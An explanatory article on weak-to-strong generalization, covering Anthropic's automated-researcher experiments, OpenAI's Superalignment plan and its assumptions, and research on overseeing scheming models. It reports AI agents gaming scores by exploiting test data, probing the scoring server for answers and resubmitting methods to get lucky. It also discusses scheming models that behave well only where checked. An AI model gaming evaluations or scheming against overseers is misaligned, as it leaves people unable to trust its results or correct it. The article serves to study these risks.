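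The comparison favored the agents. Two people working around the clock for seven days would have put in 336 hours, less than half the agents' total. The people also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. The 0.23 is therefore a baseline for known methods, not an estimate of the best that people could do.

### How the agents' methods work

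Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail, but they don't identify the one that reached 0.97.

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS and evolution strategy | Finds a direction in the student's activations that separates the answers without using labels, and favours weak labels that agree with it. Then makes small random changes to the student and keeps moving towards consistent, confident answers. | 0.93 |
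| EM posterior | Estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example and combines its label with the strong model's own answer. | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Trains on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the way the strong model groups the data. | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the supervisor's most confident labels, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. | 0.68 |
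| Epiplexity | Relabels the data with the strong model, then softens the labels it finds hardest to learn. | 0.62 |

The EM posterior method applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% probability of being better, which is odds of 4 to 1, but the weak model's label favours B. If the weak model is right on 60% of similar examples, its label multiplies the odds for A by 0.4/0.6, which lowers A's probability to 73%. If it is right on 90% of them, A's probability falls to 31%. The strong model trains on these corrected probabilities, and the method then repeats the calculation with the strong model's new predictions.

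Four of the five methods use the strong model's knowledge to judge or replace weak labels, while the MDL curriculum relies entirely on the supervisor's confidence. The method with a PGR of 0.93 also averages the predictions of 16 trained students. Unless the ceiling model's predictions were averaged in the same way, some of that method's PGR may come from the averaging.

### What the agents did to raise their scores

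Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor after noticing that the most common answer to each question was usually correct. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests. They also grouped programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups had more correct solutions. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

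Other agents used the scoring server to pick lucky seeds or work out test answers. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept cheating.

Picking the best of many submissions also inflates the score, but probably not enough to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 1,000 equally good submissions would on average score about 0.16 too high. The true figure is probably somewhat below 0.97.

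### Whether the agents' methods transfer

Results on new tasks are better evidence. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result for code. The agents developed it on the chat data, so they can't have designed it around quirks of the other two datasets. But the researchers allowed its settings to be retuned for each task, which may have raised these scores. A second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method relies on the strong model's answers before training, which were much less accurate on code.

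The production trial, on Claude Sonnet 4, found no significant gain, but it doesn't show how well the best method would work. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, while Wen and colleagues identify it as EM posterior. The larger model's signal may have been weak because the researchers had it choose between two replies with a single token. They suggest letting the model reason before choosing, but they haven't tried this.

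The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasized this failure and used the phrase "vanished in production" in its headline to describe the results. That wording is too strong for one trial of one method, but the gap between the two results is a good reason not to expect a PGR near 1 elsewhere.

Later work on automated researchers has addressed some weaknesses in the April design. Anthropic now separates the benchmarks that agents try to improve from held-out ones, and uses a third group to check that the model keeps its other abilities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) draws its human baseline from 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant problem. It cautions that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might do better. These experiments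 target other alignment failures, so they don't test whether the April gains would recur with different weak supervisors and students.

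## Judging what small supervisors show about human oversight

The gains described so far come mostly from small models supervising larger ones. They are evidence about people supervising superhuman AI only to the extent that the two cases are similar. The table lists the main differences and their likely effect on the results.

| In the experiments | When people oversee stronger models | Measured gains are probably |
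|---|---|---|
| The student has had no special training in predicting small models | The student has learned from human writing and can probably predict people well | Too high |
| The tasks resemble material in the pretraining data | The student may know things that nobody has written down | Too high |
| The supervisor learned from correct answers to the same kind of question | Nobody has correct answers to the hardest questions | Too high |
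| The supervisor makes mistakes because it is small | People make mistakes because of bias, haste or persuasive wrong answers | Too high or too low |
| The supervisor usually labels each example without help | People can use tools, ask for explanations and get help from AI | Too low |

Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, including which answers a human rater would approve. The student models in their experiments had no such practice predicting small models, so some may have learned the task partly because imitating the supervisor was hard. Their gain over the supervisor nearly vanished when the prompt contained the weak label, which made imitation easy.

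The second difference, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, is that the pretraining data probably include people's answers to similar questions. A superhuman model might instead learn its most advanced skills through reinforcement learning, without seeing a person use them. They expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit.

The DINO image models were pretrained without class labels, but they outperformed AlexNet after training on labels AlexNet produced. This suggests that weak labels can elicit a skill that wasn't demonstrated in pretraining. However, people can classify photographs easily, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak labels can elicit knowledge that no person has.

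For future work, Burns and colleagues also suggest replacing the small model with real people, such as third-graders who label questions for the strongest available models. The blog-post experiment described earlier comes close, since the model guessed the author's gender better than people did. But that model learned without human labels, so training it on the people's guesses would have tested the analogy more directly.

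The third difference may matter as much as the other two. People judging superhuman work would have to label material unlike any they had learned to judge from correct answers. When AlexNet labelled unfamiliar kinds of images, students trained naively on its labels recovered very little of the performance gap.

### The plan behind the method

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which ran the 2023 study, didn't intend to control a superintelligence directly with weak labels. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had proposed a plan with four steps:

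1. Develop a model capable enough to automate alignment research.
2. Align it with the best available methods, such as RLHF, AI assistance for human evaluators and weak-to-strong training.
3. Test the result, for example by trying to provoke bad behaviour and by examining the model's internal workings.
4. Use a large amount of computing power to have this model work out how to align much stronger ones.

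In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike divides the model's work into ordinary engineering, such as running machine learning experiments, and deciding what alignment research to do, such as which experiments could improve human oversight.

Weak-to-strong training belongs to the second step. Burns and colleagues thought the first automated researcher would probably be superhuman in important ways, so RLHF was unlikely to be enough. Weak labels would elicit its knowledge of, for example, whether a statement is true or a program is safe to run. If these judgements were robust enough, they could provide the reward for training other models. Otherwise, researchers could still ask the model individual questions, which would require less robustness.

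Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, estimates how far the methods have to reach beyond human level. He aims at models with up to 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. He roughly defines superintelligence as more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level. Naive weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four orders of magnitude he aims for, and one or two more might be covered because evaluating work is easier than producing it. Other methods would have to cover the rest.

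Leike calls the four orders of magnitude an educated guess. He also points out that models' skills are uneven. A model that outperforms human researchers at every relevant task will probably be far ahead of them at some, so the gap could be wider.

### What the plan assumes

Burns and colleagues list six assumptions behind the plan and stress that none of them necessarily holds:

- Pretrained models are intelligent but have no long-term goals, so they don't deceive their trainers.
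- The concepts that weak labels elicit can withstand optimization, or a little optimization is enough.
- Concepts such as honesty are natural to the model, and it extends them to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood what it understands.
- Progress is gradual enough for researchers to make use of somewhat superhuman models before superintelligence arrives.
- Moderately superhuman models can solve the remaining problems, so the gap to bridge is perhaps four orders of magnitude.
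- Researchers can align the first automated researcher without settling hard philosophical questions about human values.

The first assumption has held up fairly well for pretraining. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic lowers his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone causes catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. He worries more about reinforcement learning on long tasks such as running a business, because it rewards gaining resources and influence. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that such training would be catastrophic. He still considers it the most concerning threat, although developers had done little of it by late 2025.

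Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training since 2023, which complicates the plan. If trainers apply weak labels to the pretrained model, they can't elicit what it learns later. If they apply the labels after reinforcement learning, they can no longer assume that the model has no long-term goals.

The second assumption was untested when the plan appeared, and the later reward-model experiments test it only partly. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) expresses optimism that progress will be gradual, with an automated researcher emerging through many small improvements. But it also warns that automating AI research could speed up progress and leave little time to align superintelligence.

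### Rare failures and a leap of faith

One objection is that a student can have a high PGR and still fail dangerously in rare cases. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. If the student wrongly approves sabotaged code in one of every 10,000 cases, these errors lower its accuracy by only 0.01 points and its PGR by 0.05 percentage points. Testers would need about 30,000 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Burns and colleagues agree that good benchmark results won't be enough in high-stakes settings, and that researchers must also understand when and why their methods work.

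More testing doesn't solve the problem if the student behaves differently when nobody can check its work. Leike, a co-author of the 2023 paper, says that applying the method to tasks people can't check means taking a "leap of faith on generalization". He doesn't favour taking this leap. He expects superhuman models to recognize when people are taking it, which would make it a natural moment for the models to turn against them.

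*Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* (Ansh Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a way to test whether a training method would work on a scheming model, meaning one that deliberately works against its overseers. A "red team" creates copies of the strong model that try to undermine the method, and a "blue team" has to use the method to get good results from these copies. The test may be too strict for methods that read a model's internal activations, because the red team can alter them in ways a real model probably couldn't. Even so, Radhakrishnan doesn't see how to become confident that weak-to-strong methods will work on a scheming model. A commenter on his post thinks that no weak-to-strong method will do well in such tests, but that some methods that strengthen the human evaluator will.

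The sandbagging experiments described earlier are somewhat similar to this test, but weak supervision worked reliably in them only when the model couldn't tell training from deployment. Leike is worried about models that can tell the difference.

### Combining weak labels with better evaluation

Scalable oversight is meant to strengthen the evaluator, for example by having AI systems criticize each other's work or by splitting a task into parts that people can check. Weak-to-strong training is meant to make better use of imperfect labels. Radhakrishnan thinks researchers should treat the two as one research direction and compare new methods of either kind with the best methods of both kinds. In one of his examples, a person asks the model to criticize two of its own responses, picks the better one and says how confident they are. The trainer then trains a reward model on only the confident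 choices, or on all of them with an added confidence loss.

Leike suggests having people judge some debates between models, then using weak-to-strong training to extend their judgements to new debates. To address the leap of faith, he also suggests using weak-to-strong training to check a model. Developers could train their main model with scalable oversight, then compare its claims with those of a copy trained on human labels by weak-to-strong methods. They could also ask the same question in different ways, or compare the model's claims with what they know about its internal workings. Leike argues that a model that passes enough of these checks is either honest or lying extremely consistently, and that it may not be able to lie that consistently.

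This argument is weaker if the checks miss the same errors. The main model and its copy might both learn from people who overlook the same kind of error, and they would then give the same wrong answer.

Methods that combine weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight were hard to test in 2023. Radhakrishnan explains that a GPT-2-level supervisor can't follow instructions well enough to take part in scalable oversight, and the models that could were nearly as capable as the strongest ones. This is probably less of an obstacle now that small models have improved.

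Radhakrishnan also questions whether trainers need to rely on generalization from easy tasks to hard ones. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as alignment research, but people have worked on it longer and can evaluate it better. Trainers could supervise a model closely in such fields and hope its good behaviour carries over to alignment research. He expects this transfer to be easier than generalizing to harder tasks. However, a scheming model could probably tell the fields apart and behave well only where people can check its work.

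### From OpenAI's plan to Anthropic's automated researchers

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the problem. That December, alongside the weak-to-strong paper, OpenAI launched a $10 million grants programme for research on aligning superhuman AI. The team dissolved in 2024. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

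OpenAI planned to use weak-to-strong training to help align an automated researcher. Anthropic is also trying to automate alignment research, but in its April 2026 study it gave automated researchers the task of improving the method. The task suited them because every attempt can be scored by its PGR. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution would also help with problems that have no such score.

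*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

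Each method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, combined over several benchmarks. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). They also improved behaviour on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

On the seven problems for which 28 human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Each researcher had up to eight hours but couldn't test and refine their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents were caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

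One trial was closer to weak-to-strong supervision. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet had optimized for this audit, and the two models scored close together on a capability index, at 156 and 158.

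All these experiments used a benchmark or an automated audit to judge whether a method worked. The study therefore doesn't show how people could oversee research that has no such measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. Chen and colleagues also haven't tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

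### What laboratory researchers say about readiness

In November 2025, Hubinger considered most current models pretty well aligned, but he thought researchers had not yet faced the hardest problems because people could still review what the models did. Leike similarly wrote in January 2026 that alignment was still "on easy mode". He reported little progress on hard tasks without clear measures of success, even though Anthropic's scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025.

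Leike thought an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". He expected it to be about as good as a human researcher, and he expected his team to be able to understand its work because alignment is their field. But the 2023 paper had predicted that this model would be superhuman in important ways. If Leike's newer view is right, ordinary human review might be enough to align the first automated researcher, and weak-to-strong training would matter mainly for later models. If the model's skills are as uneven as he predicted in 2023, some of its work will be too advanced for its reviewers.

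*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a blog post from March 2026, argues that models have already passed the level at which reliable human supervision can keep them safe. It says alignment has kept improving partly because models can monitor one another, which works only if they don't scheme or collude. The post reports no very significant signs of either at that time, but it disagrees that alignment is already good enough to leave the rest to an automated researcher. In August, Chen and colleagues warned that the most capable models can develop failures that no one has a benchmark for yet, citing Anthropic's investigation of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

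Seth Herd of the Astera Institute told Transformer that good behaviour in limited assistant roles is "very little evidence" of how more capable models will behave when they work independently. Hubinger supports automating alignment research but thinks people must also keep working on the hard problems. Otherwise, they won't know what to ask of an automated researcher or how to judge its work, and the researcher may not have time to solve everything at the end.

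Leike suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times. A reader commented on his post that closely related models may make the same mistakes, whereas human research groups tend to make different ones and can correct one another. This weakness in automated research also applies to Leike's remedy, because if the same model does every replication, an error in its judgement could go uncorrected in all of them.
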